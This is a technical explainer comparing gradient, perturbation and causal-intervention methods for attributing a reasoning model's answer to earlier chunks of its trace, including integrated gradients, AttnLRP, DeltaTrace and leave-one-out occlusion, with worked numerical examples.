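# Tracing a reasoning model's output to earlier text: gradient, perturbation and causal-intervention methods compared

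## What does it mean to attribute an output to an earlier chunk?

Attribution means giving each earlier piece of text a score for how much it contributed to a chosen later output. Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes describe this as finding which parts of the input mattered most for the output. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so much of the text its answer depends on is text it wrote itself. The trace is everything the model generates in one run, including the answer. People want attribution scores so they can audit a model's reasoning, which means checking whether the steps it wrote had any part in the answer. The scores also help them find the step where an error came in and trace a statement back to the passage that supplied it.

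Gradient methods compute attribution scores from derivatives of the output with respect to the input. Perturbation methods remove or mask text and record the change in the output. Methods usually called causal interventions block attention between parts of the text, swap internal states between runs, or have the model regenerate the rest of the trace.

### From tokens to log-probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It looks up a vector for each token, the token's embedding, and passes these vectors through a transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer updates the vector at every position in two steps. In the notation of *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), slightly simplified, layer *l*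 computes

$$X_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} = X^{(l-1)} + \text{Attention}\big(\text{LN}(X^{(l-1)})\big)$$

$$X^{(l)} = X_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} + \text{FeedForward}\big(\text{LN}(X_{\text{mid}}^{(l)})\big)$$

where LN rescales the vectors. The feed-forward step treats each position separately. Attention moves information between positions: each position assigns weights to itself and to the positions before it, and takes in a mixture of what they hold in those proportions. It cannot look ahead. The vector at a position after a given layer is its hidden state. Because layers follow one another, a hidden state in the middle of a trace may already contain material from the beginning, and a later position that attends to the middle picks this material up second-hand.

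From the last hidden state at each position the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. Researchers usually work with the natural logarithm of this probability, measured in nats. A probability of 0.90 is about −0.1 nats, and a loss of 0.7 nats halves a probability. Over a longer stretch of text the logarithms add up. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, write the log-probability of a piece of the trace $y_t$, given the prompt $x$ and the earlier pieces $y_{<t}$, as

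$$\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \sum_j \log P(y_{t,j} \mid x, y_{<t}, y_{t,<j})$$

where $y_{t,j}$ is the *j*-th token of the piece. Their method, AttriCoT, then divides by the number of tokens so that long and short pieces are comparable.

A model generates text by sampling a token from these probabilities, appending it and repeating, so one prompt can lead to many different traces. In fixed-text scoring, also called teacher forcing, the model runs once over existing text, and the experimenter records the probability it gives to each next token in that text. The prediction at each position depends only on the text up to that point, so a single pass recovers the probabilities from every step of the original generation. Nothing is sampled, so a second pass gives the same numbers.

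### Sentences or fixed lengths

A score for every token would be hard to read, so researchers divide the trace into chunks. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) uses sentences, on the grounds that they are more coherent than tokens, often coincide with reasoning steps, and are less likely than paragraphs to combine several steps. Its 20 traces of competition-style mathematics averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, or about 29 tokens per sentence.

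*Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)* (Chang, 2026) uses chunks of 16 tokens instead, which would divide a trace of that average length into about 263 pieces. Sentences vary in length, and removing a long one removes more text, so a large effect may reflect length as much as content. Fixed-size chunks control for this, but a cut every 16 tokens can fall in the middle of an equation.

The two approaches also don't specify whether to score the prompt. Wei and colleagues score pieces of both the prompt and the trace, while Chang leaves the prompt out. In a ranking that omits the prompt, a number in the problem statement can't receive credit, however heavily the model relied on it.

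### What an attribution question has to state

An attribution question is incomplete until it states what the experimenter changes, what stays fixed, and which target score the experimenter reads.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that, for prediction models in general, asking how far an input is responsible for an output makes sense only after one has specified what the input should be instead. One can delete a chunk, replace it with neutral filler, or replace it with another sentence, and the question is different in each case. Deleting "3 boxes make 36 pens" removes a figure, whereas replacing it with "3 boxes make 30 pens" supplies a conflicting one.

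Tracing an output to an earlier chunk requires more care about what stays fixed than other kinds of attribution do. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 explanation methods by how each removes a feature, which model behaviour it explains, and how it summarizes the feature's influence. Occlusion, for example, sets features to zero, explains the prediction, and removes features one at a time. The scheme has no separate category for what stays fixed. A classifier that takes in a whole image at once hardly needs one, because the other features can keep their values. In a trace, however, the model wrote the text between the chunk and the answer after reading the chunk, so the researcher must separately decide whether to keep that text.

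The target score is the quantity that an attribution method explains. The gradient methods that *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reviews all explain one number, such as a token's log-probability or its logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Bogdan and colleagues instead compare whole distributions over answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Because this divergence is never negative, it can show that a sentence mattered but not whether the sentence favoured the answer or worked against it. The sign of a change in log-probability does show this. Chang's target is the shift in the model's log-probabilities at a few uncertain points in the trace, measured along the direction the trace actually took. Two rankings with different targets may disagree even if both methods work perfectly.

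### Three reaches of influence

Take an invented problem: pens come in boxes of 12, Ana buys 3 boxes and gives 5 pens away, and the model has to say how many she has left. The trace reads:

> 3 boxes of 12 make 36 pens. She gives away 5, and 36 − 5 = 31. Answer: 31

Call the first sentence C, the second M, and the final number A. The influence of C on A can travel by three routes.

```
C ───────── A reads C directly ─────────────────> A    reach (a)

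C ──> hidden states of M, same words ───────────> A    reach (b) adds this

C ──> which words the model writes as M ────────> A    reach (c) adds this
```

Under reach (a), only the position that predicts A loses access to C, and the rest of the computation stays the same. If the log-probability of "31" falls from −0.1 to −0.3, the effect is 0.2 nats. Chang's intervention has this reach because it blocks attention to a chunk at only one later position. Chang notes that it does not erase information from the chunk that other hidden states already contain.

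Reach (b) includes those hidden states. The model processed the words of M while attending to C, so the state at "36" in M may reflect that an earlier line had worked out the figure. If we block every position after C from attending to it but keep M's wording, the log-probability of "31" might fall to −0.6, an effect of 0.5 nats. Bogdan and colleagues block attention in this way in one of their experiments. AttriCoT gets the same reach by deleting the chunk and scoring the remaining text unchanged.

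Under reach (c), the wording of M can change too. Without C, the model might still work out 36, or it might subtract 5 from 12 and answer 7. Suppose that 90 percent of continuations end in "31" with C and 37 percent without it. Removing C then lowers the logarithm of that share by 0.9 nats. Bogdan and colleagues, and later Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) in *Thought Branches*, measure this reach by resampling, which means having the model generate the rest of the trace many times.

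| Reach | Change | Kept fixed | Probability of "31", before and after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | A cannot read C | Words of M and its hidden states | 0.90 → 0.74 | 0.2 nats |
| (b) | Nothing after C can read C | Words of M | 0.90 → 0.55 | 0.5 nats |
| (c) | C is gone and the model writes on | Only the text before C | 0.90 → 0.37 | 0.9 nats |

All three numbers can be correct, so a report that C "contributed 0.5 nats" is uninformative unless it states the reach. The last row also has a slightly different target score, because its probability averages over everything the model might write in between, whereas the other rows take one particular M as given.

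The routes through a transformer interact, so the share of an effect that each one gets depends on the order in which the experimenter blocks them. Subtraction therefore can't establish that 0.3 nats come from the hidden states of M and 0.4 from its wording, as it could in a linear system. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, gives a linear example in which X affects Y directly with strength 0.35 and also through Z, with strength 0.2 from X to Z and 0.65 from Z to Y. The indirect effect is 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13 and the total is 0.48. An analysis that controls for Z recovers only the 0.35. Keeping the words of M fixed is the same operation, with the words in the place of Z.

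A wider reach also doesn't always give a bigger number, because one route can work against another. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tests prompts containing hints that point to a particular answer, and separates each hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the written reasoning. In several settings, the effect through the reasoning was larger. But for one model, Qwen-3-32B, that effect was consistently negative when the hint was in the question's metadata, meaning the written reasoning pulled the model away from the hinted answer. In that case, reach (c) would be lower than reach (b).

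The meaning of "direct" varies between papers. Bogdan and colleagues say that blocking attention isolates direct effects, although their intervention, which has reach (b), also removes whatever the chunk contributed through intermediate hidden states. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) treats the entire reasoning chain as the intermediate step between problem and answer, so a direct effect there is one that bypasses the written steps. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines direct and indirect effects relative to a chosen set of intermediate variables, so an effect can be direct with respect to the words but indirect with respect to the hidden states.

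One of the traces that Bogdan and colleagues examine shows how much the choice matters in practice. The model has to work out how many digits the base-16 number 66666 has in binary. It first multiplies five digits by four bits and gets 20, which is wrong because the leading zero does not count. In sentence 13 it proposes converting the number to decimal instead, which leads it to the correct answer, 19. When the researchers resample from each sentence, accuracy jumps at sentence 13. The jump does not appear when they interrupt the trace and force an immediate answer, because sentence 13 contains no result to copy and affects the answer only through the calculation that the model writes afterwards. Across their whole set of traces, forced answers give the most weight to sentences that calculate, while resampling gives more weight to sentences that plan or backtrack.

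They also compared blocked attention with resampling across pairs of sentences. The rank correlation averaged 0.20 over 20 traces, and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Reach probably explains part of the low correlation, but it cannot explain all of it, because the resampling scores are noisy and the two methods measure different targets.

Researchers disagree about which reach deserves attention. Macar and colleagues argue that a single trace is not enough to support claims about causal influence, because the model could have written many others. Wei and colleagues reply in effect that a user sees one trace and may want that one explained, which forward passes can do with far less compute than resampling. Chang sees a problem with each approach: editing a chunk while keeping the later text fixed produces something the model would not have written, while resampling often produces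 a trace too different to compare easily. These researchers differ mostly over which question to ask. Finding out what the model drew on when it produced this answer, given this text, requires (a) or (b), while finding out whether it would have reached the answer without the chunk requires (c).

### Occlusion is an intervention too

The usual procedure for occlusion, a perturbation method, is described by Bau Lab. The experimenter runs the model on the full input to get the output probability *p*, removes token *i*, runs the model again to get *p<sub>i</sub>*, and takes *p* − *p<sub>i</sub>* as the score. This changes one input and leaves the others fixed. Janzing and colleagues treat an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output, and setting them as an intervention in the sense of the do-operator, the standard notation for fixing a variable's value rather than observing it. The literature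 still often contrasts perturbation methods with causal ones. Wei and colleagues write that perturbation-based methods broadly measure correlations and do not establish causality, although AttriCoT itself deletes chunks and records what happens.

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, appear to disagree, but their warning is about the world outside the model. They study the same kind of difference, with a feature present and then at its baseline while the rest stays constant, and they count the erasure of text representations as an example. They call the result a "model intervention effect" and say it is inherently a matter of association. Their example is a model that predicts more drownings when its ice cream sales figure goes up, although ice cream sales don't cause drownings. Raising the sales figure does cause the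 model's prediction to rise, and Janzing and colleagues expressly limit their claim to that technical system. Tracing an output concerns the same system, since the aim is to find out whether the model used a sentence, regardless of whether the sentence is true.

The contrast between perturbation and causal intervention is therefore between kinds of intervention. Occlusion acts on the text, attention masking on the links between positions, and activation patching on internal states, while resampling changes the text and has the model continue from there. One weakness of occlusion is that text with a part missing may be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything the model would normally produce or meet. Attention masking has the same weakness, as Bogdan and colleagues concede of their own experiment.

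A gradient score uses the slope at the model's actual input to estimate what a change to that input would do, without making the change. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes gradient-based attribution as a first-order expansion of the model around its actual input, and *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) presents gradient times input as an approximation to the effect of varying the input. Covert and colleagues speak of infinitesimal perturbations, though gradient methods don't actually perform them. In fixed-text scoring, the estimate covers reach (b), because the derivative runs both through direct reading of the chunk and through the hidden states in between. It cannot cover (c), because the calculation treats the words of the trace as given.

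## How do gradient methods score a chunk?

A gradient method starts with a finished trace and one target score F, such as the log-probability of "31" in the pens problem. The model runs once over the stored text, using fixed-text scoring, to compute F. Backpropagation, which is also used to train models, then works backwards from F through the layers, multiplying local derivatives. For each token *i*, this produces a vector $g_i = \partial F/\partial e_i$, with one slope for each dimension of the token's embedding $e_i$. A single backward pass gives these vectors for every token in the prompt and the trace, whereas occlusion needs a new run for each chunk.

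Embeddings often have thousands of dimensions, so the experimenter reduces each vector to one number per token. Two common ways of doing this are

$$\text{gradient norm}_i = \lVert g_i \rVert \qquad\qquad \text{gradient times input}_i = g_i \cdot e_i$$

The gradient norm measures how strongly F responds to a small change in the token's embedding. It is never negative, so it can't distinguish text that supported the answer from text that worked against it. Gradient times input, which can be positive or negative, estimates how much F would fall if the token's embedding were set to zero, and it is exact when F is linear in that embedding. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compare it to the practice of interpreting a linear model by multiplying each coefficient by its feature's value. A chunk's score is usually the sum of its tokens' scores.

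*Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) applied both formulas to written-out reasoning before today's reasoning models existed. The study used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and 50 questions from each of four datasets. Prompting the model to explain itself before answering lowered the scores of the relevant words in the question, but the scores also varied less when the researchers reworded the question or sampled the output again. Different gradient methods gave significantly different values. The study is mainly of historical interest now, since explanations didn't generally improve the accuracy of models that small.

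### Saturation and integrated gradients

A slope describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the actual input. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with the function

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the gradient norm and gradient times input are both 0. Yet moving x from 2 back to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. The function has saturated.

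A language model's output saturates in a similar way when the model is almost certain. Suppose only two tokens are possible at the answer position, and a chunk raises the correct token's logit by 4.6. The token's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.99, and its log-probability rises by 0.68 nats. The slope of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 minus its probability, or 0.01 here, so the gradient estimate is 0.01 × 4.6 = 0.046 nats, about a fifteenth of the true effect. This saturation shrinks every chunk's score by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking. Saturation deeper in the network can change the ranking, because it can affect some chunks and not others.

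Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input $e'$ to the actual input $e$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (e_i - e'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(e' + \alpha (e - e')\big)}{\partial e_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with 0 as the reference, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which matches the actual change in the output.

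The match is a general property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = F(e) - F(e')$$

Integrated gradients scores add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline, which follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Software replaces the integral with a sum over *m* points on the path between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5 percent of the integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the measured difference, and adding points if they don't. Each point needs its own forward and backward pass, so integrated gradients with 50 points takes roughly 50 times as much computation as gradient times input.

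Completeness fixes the sum of the scores, but many different sets of scores have the same sum. For example, min(x₁, x₂) rises from 0 to 1 when the inputs move from (0, 0) to (1, 3). On the straight path between these points, x₁ is always the smaller input, so integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. The Shapley–Shubik method, which changes the inputs one at a time and averages over the possible orders, gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other is somewhat subjective, but they prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that such uniqueness results fix the class of attribution methods and the path in advance, so the method still depends on assumptions.

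### Choices that reorder the chunks

Changing the reference input can reverse the ranking of two tokens, even in a linear model. Suppose token A has the one-number embedding 3 and slope 1, while token B has embedding 1 and slope 2. With a reference of 0, A scores 3 and B scores 2. With a reference of −2, A scores 5 and B scores 6.

Sundararajan and colleagues suggest the all-zero embedding as the reference for text. They admit that it isn't a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero naturally represents a word with no importance. Other researchers use the embedding of a padding or end-of-sequence token, which at least appears in the model's training inputs. Whichever reference one picks, the points between it and the real text are mixtures that don't correspond to any text. Sundararajan and colleagues also advise choosing a reference for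 which F is near zero, but their F is a probability. When F is a log-probability, zero means certainty, so one can only read the scores as shares of the difference between the log-probability given the real text and the log-probability given the reference.

The choice of target, F, matters as much. If F is the log-probability of the token "31", each chunk is scored by its effect on that token. If F is the log-probability of a whole answer such as "31 pens.", F sums the log-probabilities of several tokens, and the tokens the model was unsure of have the largest gradients. If the model is 99 percent sure of "31" but undecided between "pens" and a full stop, most of the gradient will go to text that affects the phrasing.

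A contrastive target is the difference between two logits, such as the logit of "31" minus the logit of "36". Text that makes numbers in general more likely raises both logits, so its effect cancels, while text that favours 31 over 36 still scores. When these two tokens share nearly all the probability, the gradient of the log-probability of "31" is the gradient of this difference multiplied by a constant, so gradient times input ranks the chunks identically for both targets. The rankings can differ when a third candidate, such as "7", also has a non-negligible probability.

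The last choice is how to turn token scores into a chunk score. In this invented example, three rules produce three different winners:

| Chunk | Token scores | Sum | Mean | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.9, −0.8, +0.7, −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.05 | **3.0** |
| 2 | six tokens at +0.2 | **1.2** | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | +0.5, +0.4 | 0.9 | **0.45** | 0.9 |

Chunk 1 contains the tokens with the largest effects, but these have opposite signs and cancel when added. A sum is reasonable if the aim is to predict how removing the whole chunk would affect the answer, because the supporting and opposing tokens would be removed together. Absolute values are more suitable for finding chunks whose tokens have large effects in either direction, but they also include noise and don't distinguish support from opposition. The mean removes the advantage of long chunks and favours short ones with a few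 strong tokens. Only the sum preserves completeness, meaning that the chunk scores still add up to the difference in F.

### Relevance propagation

Relevance propagation also moves backwards through the network, but it hands down shares of the output instead of derivatives. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes it, the contributions in each layer should sum to the logit being explained. In a linear layer with inputs $x_i$ and weights $w_{ij}$, each output *j* distributes its relevance $R_j$ in proportion to what each input contributed:

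$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

In practice a small constant keeps the denominator away from zero.

Attention is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. The model computes attention weights by matching query vectors against key vectors, then uses the weights to mix a third set of vectors, the values. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) extends relevance propagation to these steps and reports that this takes about as much computation as one backward pass. Its rule splits relevance equally between weights and values, and again between queries and keys. It uses a first-order approximation for the softmax, the function that turns matching scores into weights that sum to 1. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the whole procedure as the input multiplied by a gradient with altered local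 derivatives, which makes it similar to gradient times input.

Halving makes the scores depend on the order in which the network multiplies its inputs, even when the function is the same. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network first multiplies 2 by 3, the numbers 2, 3 and 4 receive scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, they receive 12, 6 and 6. Integrated gradients with a zero reference give each number 8 in both cases.

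The choice of rule also affects how well scores agree with the effect of deletion. You et al. compared scores with the effect of masking single tokens in BERT, which they had trained to classify texts by sentiment. On short movie-review excerpts, AttnLRP's average correlation with that effect was 0.22, while a variant that treats the attention weights as constants reached 0.52. On full-length reviews, the two correlations were nearly equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. Integrated gradients had a correlation near zero on both datasets. These results come from classifiers reading short texts, so they may not carry over to long traces. Masking a token also creates off-distribution input.

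AttnLRP doesn't guarantee the total either. Its softmax rule, as You et al. give it, multiplies the incoming relevance by the matching score itself, so if all the matching scores in a row are 0, no relevance passes further along that route.

### DeltaTrace

DeltaTrace, which Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, designed for reasoning models, starts from a measured change and divides exactly that change. The model runs twice over the same stored response *y*. In one run the prompt is intact. In the reference run, end-of-sequence tokens replace all the prompt tokens under study, each at its original position. The target score is the log-probability of a chosen span $\mathcal{T}$ of the response, which may be the answer alone or the reasoning and answer together:

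$$F(x; y) = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \qquad\qquad \Delta F = F(x_1; y) - F(x_0; y)$$

where $x_1$ is the original prompt and $x_0$ the masked one. The wording of the response stays fixed while its hidden states change, so the method has reach (b).

Ordinary backpropagation multiplies tangent slopes, which are derivatives at the actual input. DeltaTrace replaces them with secant slopes, which connect the values from the two runs. If an activation goes from $a_0$ to $a_1$ and the next one from $h_0$ to $h_1$, the local slope is

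$$\frac{\Delta h}{\Delta a} = \frac{h_1 - h_0}{a_1 - a_0}$$

For the saturated function f above, the tangent at x = 2 has slope 0, but the secant from 0 to 2 has slope ½. Multiplying the secant's slope by the distance of 2 gives the correct change of 1, without a path of intermediate points.

Attention again requires a decision. Write *P* for the attention weights, *V* for the values and *Y = PV* for the output. When both factors change,

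$$\Delta Y = P_0\, \Delta V + \Delta P\, V_0 + \Delta P\, \Delta V$$

and the last term belongs to neither factor alone. DeltaTrace gives half of it to each, which is the same as using the average of the two runs as the slope:

$$\Delta Y = \bar{P}\, \Delta V + \Delta P\, \bar{V}$$

Suppose one weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and its value from 1 to 3. Their product, the output, rises by 1.6, from 0.2 to 1.8. The change in value contributes 0.4, the change in weight 0.4, and their interaction 0.8. Splitting the interaction equally gives each factor a score of 0.8. Derivatives at the original input, where the weight is 0.6 and the value is 3, give 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for the value and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for the weight. These scores add up to 2.4 instead of 1.6 because they count the interaction twice.

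For the softmax, the secant rule has to respect the fact that a gain for one position is a loss for the others. Liang and colleagues use the logarithmic mean of each position's two probabilities, $q_i$ in the reference run and $p_i$ in the original run,

$$\ell_i = \frac{p_i - q_i}{\ln(p_i / q_i)}$$

and convert a slope $m_{p,i}$ on the probability into a slope on the matching score:

$$m_{z,i} = \ell_i\,(m_{p,i} - \bar{m}_p)$$

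Here $\bar{m}_p$ is the average incoming slope, weighted by the $\ell_i$. The same construction also applies to the model's final probabilities over the vocabulary. In the earlier case, where the answer's probability moves from 0.50 to 0.99, it gives a slope of about 0.149 instead of 0.01. Multiplying 0.149 by 4.6 recovers the 0.68 nats that the gradient missed.

The reverse pass begins with a slope of 1 at F and carries these local slopes back to the embeddings. Each token's score is its propagated slope $m_{e_i}$ times the difference between its own embedding and the end-of-sequence embedding:

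$$A_i = m_{e_i} \cdot \Delta e_i \qquad\qquad \sum_i A_i = \Delta F$$

The token scores sum to ΔF because each local rule fully accounts for the change in an operation's output using the changes in its inputs. Replacing an operation's contribution with the contributions of its inputs therefore leaves the total unchanged at every step back to the tokens. The scores are signed and measured in nats, and adding them gives the score for a sentence or passage. A token that is the same in both runs scores zero.

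The division among tokens doesn't have this guarantee. In the attention example, one could give the whole interaction to the value, so that the value gets 1.2 and the weight 0.4, or give it to the weight, which reverses the shares. Both divisions add up to 1.6. An equal split is symmetric, but the measurement doesn't require it, and Liang and colleagues describe the slopes as holding "under the chosen allocation rules". The choice affects which words receive credit. In one of their examples, a passage names the playwright William Shakespeare and the composer William Walton, and the question is about "the author of the play". Credit assigned to the values goes back towards the name that the model read, while credit assigned to the weights goes partly to the words that led it to read that name instead of the other.

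DeltaTrace's product rule also shares the weakness that You and colleagues found in AttnLRP. With a zero reference, it divides the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 among the three factors as 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies 2 and 3 first, or as 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 and 4 first. Sundararajan and colleagues objected in 2017 that methods built on finite slopes can score equivalent networks differently. This matters less when explaining one particular model, whose order of operations is fixed, but the scores still partly reflect how engineers wrote the computation.

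The total is also a joint effect, so a chunk's DeltaTrace score doesn't predict what happens when that chunk alone is removed. If two sentences in the prompt state the same fact, masking both might lower F by 2 nats while masking either one barely changes it. Occlusion would then give each sentence a score near zero, whereas DeltaTrace would divide the 2 nats between them. Both results are correct for the interventions they measure.

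DeltaTrace needs two forward runs and one reverse pass. Liang and colleagues report that it took a total of 11.4 seconds on 16 examples with Qwen3-8B, compared with 12.2 seconds for FlashTrace, an earlier method for long responses. DeltaTrace also had the best deletion scores on most of their tasks. For newer models that replace part of their attention with a recurrent memory, DeltaTrace computes slopes for the two possible orders of change and averages them. It scores only prompt tokens. The equations would also allow a researcher to score chunks of reasoning by treating the first part of a trace as the prompt and the rest as the response, but the paper doesn't report any experiments that do this.

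### Integrated gradients on segments of long traces

Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, a paper at the ICLR conference, do score the reasoning itself. They cut traces wherever a new paragraph opens with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". For each token they compute integrated gradients towards the correct answer, with a padding token as the reference and 50 points on the path. For a segment S of N tokens they then define

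$$\text{Strength}(S) = \frac{\sum_{n} |\text{IG}_n|}{\sqrt{N}} \qquad\qquad \text{Consistency}(S) = \frac{\left|\sum_{n} \text{IG}_n\right|}{\sum_{n} |\text{IG}_n|}$$

Consistency is 1 when all tokens push in the same direction and near 0 when they cancel. In the table above, chunk 1 has a strength of 1.5 and a consistency of 0.07, while chunks 2 and 3 have strengths of 0.49 and 0.64 and a consistency of 1. Wang and colleagues use absolute values because the opening segments of a trace often have negative sums, even though they set up the problem. They call a segment important if it is among the strongest segments that together make up 70 percent of the total strength and its consistency is at most 0.8. They think very consistent segments tend to be shallow elaborations of a result the model already has.

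Wang and colleagues first examined traces that R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, had written for problems in the LIMO mathematics dataset. About 30 to 40 percent of segments held 80 percent of the total strength. To check the ranking, they added segments one at a time and had the model answer 32 times after each addition. The important segments raised the share of correct answers more than the others did. Another model judged 49 percent of the unimportant segments to be unfinished thoughts, compared with 26 percent of the important ones. Length may still affect the ranking, because dividing by the square root of N only partly corrects for it. A segment four times as long with the same average absolute score gets twice the strength. The important segments made up 33 percent of segments but 45 percent of tokens. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unimportant segments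 repeating earlier text or breaking off early.

They then trained models only on the important segments. With greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 46.9 percent accuracy over six benchmarks, compared with 44.8 percent after training on full traces, and its outputs were 18 percent shorter. With sampled answers, the difference was smaller: 51.7 percent against 50.9, while training on randomly chosen segments gave 50.8. Without the consistency criterion, greedy accuracy was still 46.9 percent and sampled accuracy was 51.4, so the criterion mostly served to shorten the outputs. Using a finer list of phrases to split the traces raised greedy accuracy to 51.5 percent, but sampled accuracy barely changed, at 51.5. The change in chunking therefore affected greedy accuracy more than training on important segments did,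 which suggests that the greedy figures are noisy.

A training gain is indirect evidence about attribution. For the models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the dataset supplied training traces written by stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1. The scores came from running the 7-billion-parameter model on those traces, so they describe what that model relied on, which may differ from what the stronger models relied on when writing them.

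Wang and colleagues prefer integrated gradients to leaving out one segment at a time, because omitting a segment often changes little while the later text remains in place. Integrated gradients also keep the later words, so they don't reach any further in the sense of (c). The results probably differ because integrated gradients usually move all the embeddings towards the reference at once. This also weakens any later sentence that repeats an earlier result, so the earlier sentence can receive credit that it would not get if the repetition stayed intact.

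### Gradients as stand-ins for interventions

*Matryoshka attribution* compares gradients with interventions, but it scores internal components such as attention heads rather than chunks of text. A direct intervention replaces a component's activation on the original prompt with its activation on an altered prompt and records the effect. Gradient times input estimates this effect by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient at the original activation. The paper calls gradient estimates a potentially unreliable approximation of the intervention.

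The paper's own method learns the scores through training. Each training step picks a random number *k* and keeps the original activations of roughly the *k* highest-scoring components. It blends the others towards their altered activations and adjusts all the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Because *k* varies, training yields a single ranking in which the best 10 components are also among the best 100. The paper proves that the gradient at the first training step is gradient times input on the partly altered run, shifted so that the scores average zero. After one full step, the expected scores are a similarly shifted and weighted form of integrated gradients. Further training can move the scores away from both.

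On a public benchmark of twelve combinations of models and tasks, the learned ranking scored 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. The weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads largely as it did, but ranked feed-forward blocks differently. Rankings from direct interventions, AttnLRP and expected gradients (which sample random points on the path of integrated gradients) were all close to the learned one. In some settings, integrated gradients also matched or beat the learned ranking at finding very small sets of sufficient components. These results are therefore evidence against particular gradient estimates more than against gradients in general, and they come from short prompts without long traces.

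The same paper cites a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) about methods that are complete, meaning their scores always add up to the total, and linear, meaning the scores for a sum of two models are the sum of their scores. Such methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds to small changes in its input. Integrated gradients have both properties.

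## How do occlusion and other perturbation methods score a chunk?

Leave-one-out occlusion, the simplest perturbation method, applies the procedure from Bau Lab's notes to the chunks of a stored trace. The experimenter takes out one chunk, measures the target score F with fixed-text scoring, puts the chunk back and takes out the next. The score of chunk *i* is the drop in F:

$$s_i = F(\text{all chunks}) - F(\text{all chunks except } i)$$

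Leave-one-out needs one run for the full text and one more for each chunk (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024, *AttriBoT*), so a trace of 144 sentences takes 145 runs. The words after the missing chunk stay the same, so the method has reach (b).

The full-text score is the same for every chunk, so the ranking depends only on F after each removal. The ranking is therefore the same whether F is the answer's probability, its logarithm or its logit, because all three rise and fall together. Methods that average over many removals can rank chunks differently depending on which of the three is used.

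### What else a removal disturbs

Deleting the first sentence of the pens trace leaves "She gives away 5, and 36 − 5 = 31. Answer: 31", which no longer explains where 36 comes from. Every later token also moves to an earlier position, by the length of the deleted sentence, so the answer is closer to the question. If the chunks have a fixed length, deleting one can join half of one equation to half of another.

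Later sentences may also refer back to the missing one. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." If the middle sentence is removed, "He" refers to John, and the score of the Charlie sentence then includes the effect of this new claim about John. Reasoning traces have the same problem wherever a line opens with a phrase like "substituting this back". In one dataset of short titled documents, Cohen-Wang and colleagues partly avoid the problem by keeping a document's title whenever at least one of its sentences remains.

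Replacing the chunk with the same number of neutral tokens keeps the rest of the text in its original positions. It still breaks the grammar, and a later "this" now refers to a gap instead of to the wrong sentence. The filler also carries meaning. A row of underscores looks like a blank to fill in, and an end-of-sequence token normally marks the end of a text.

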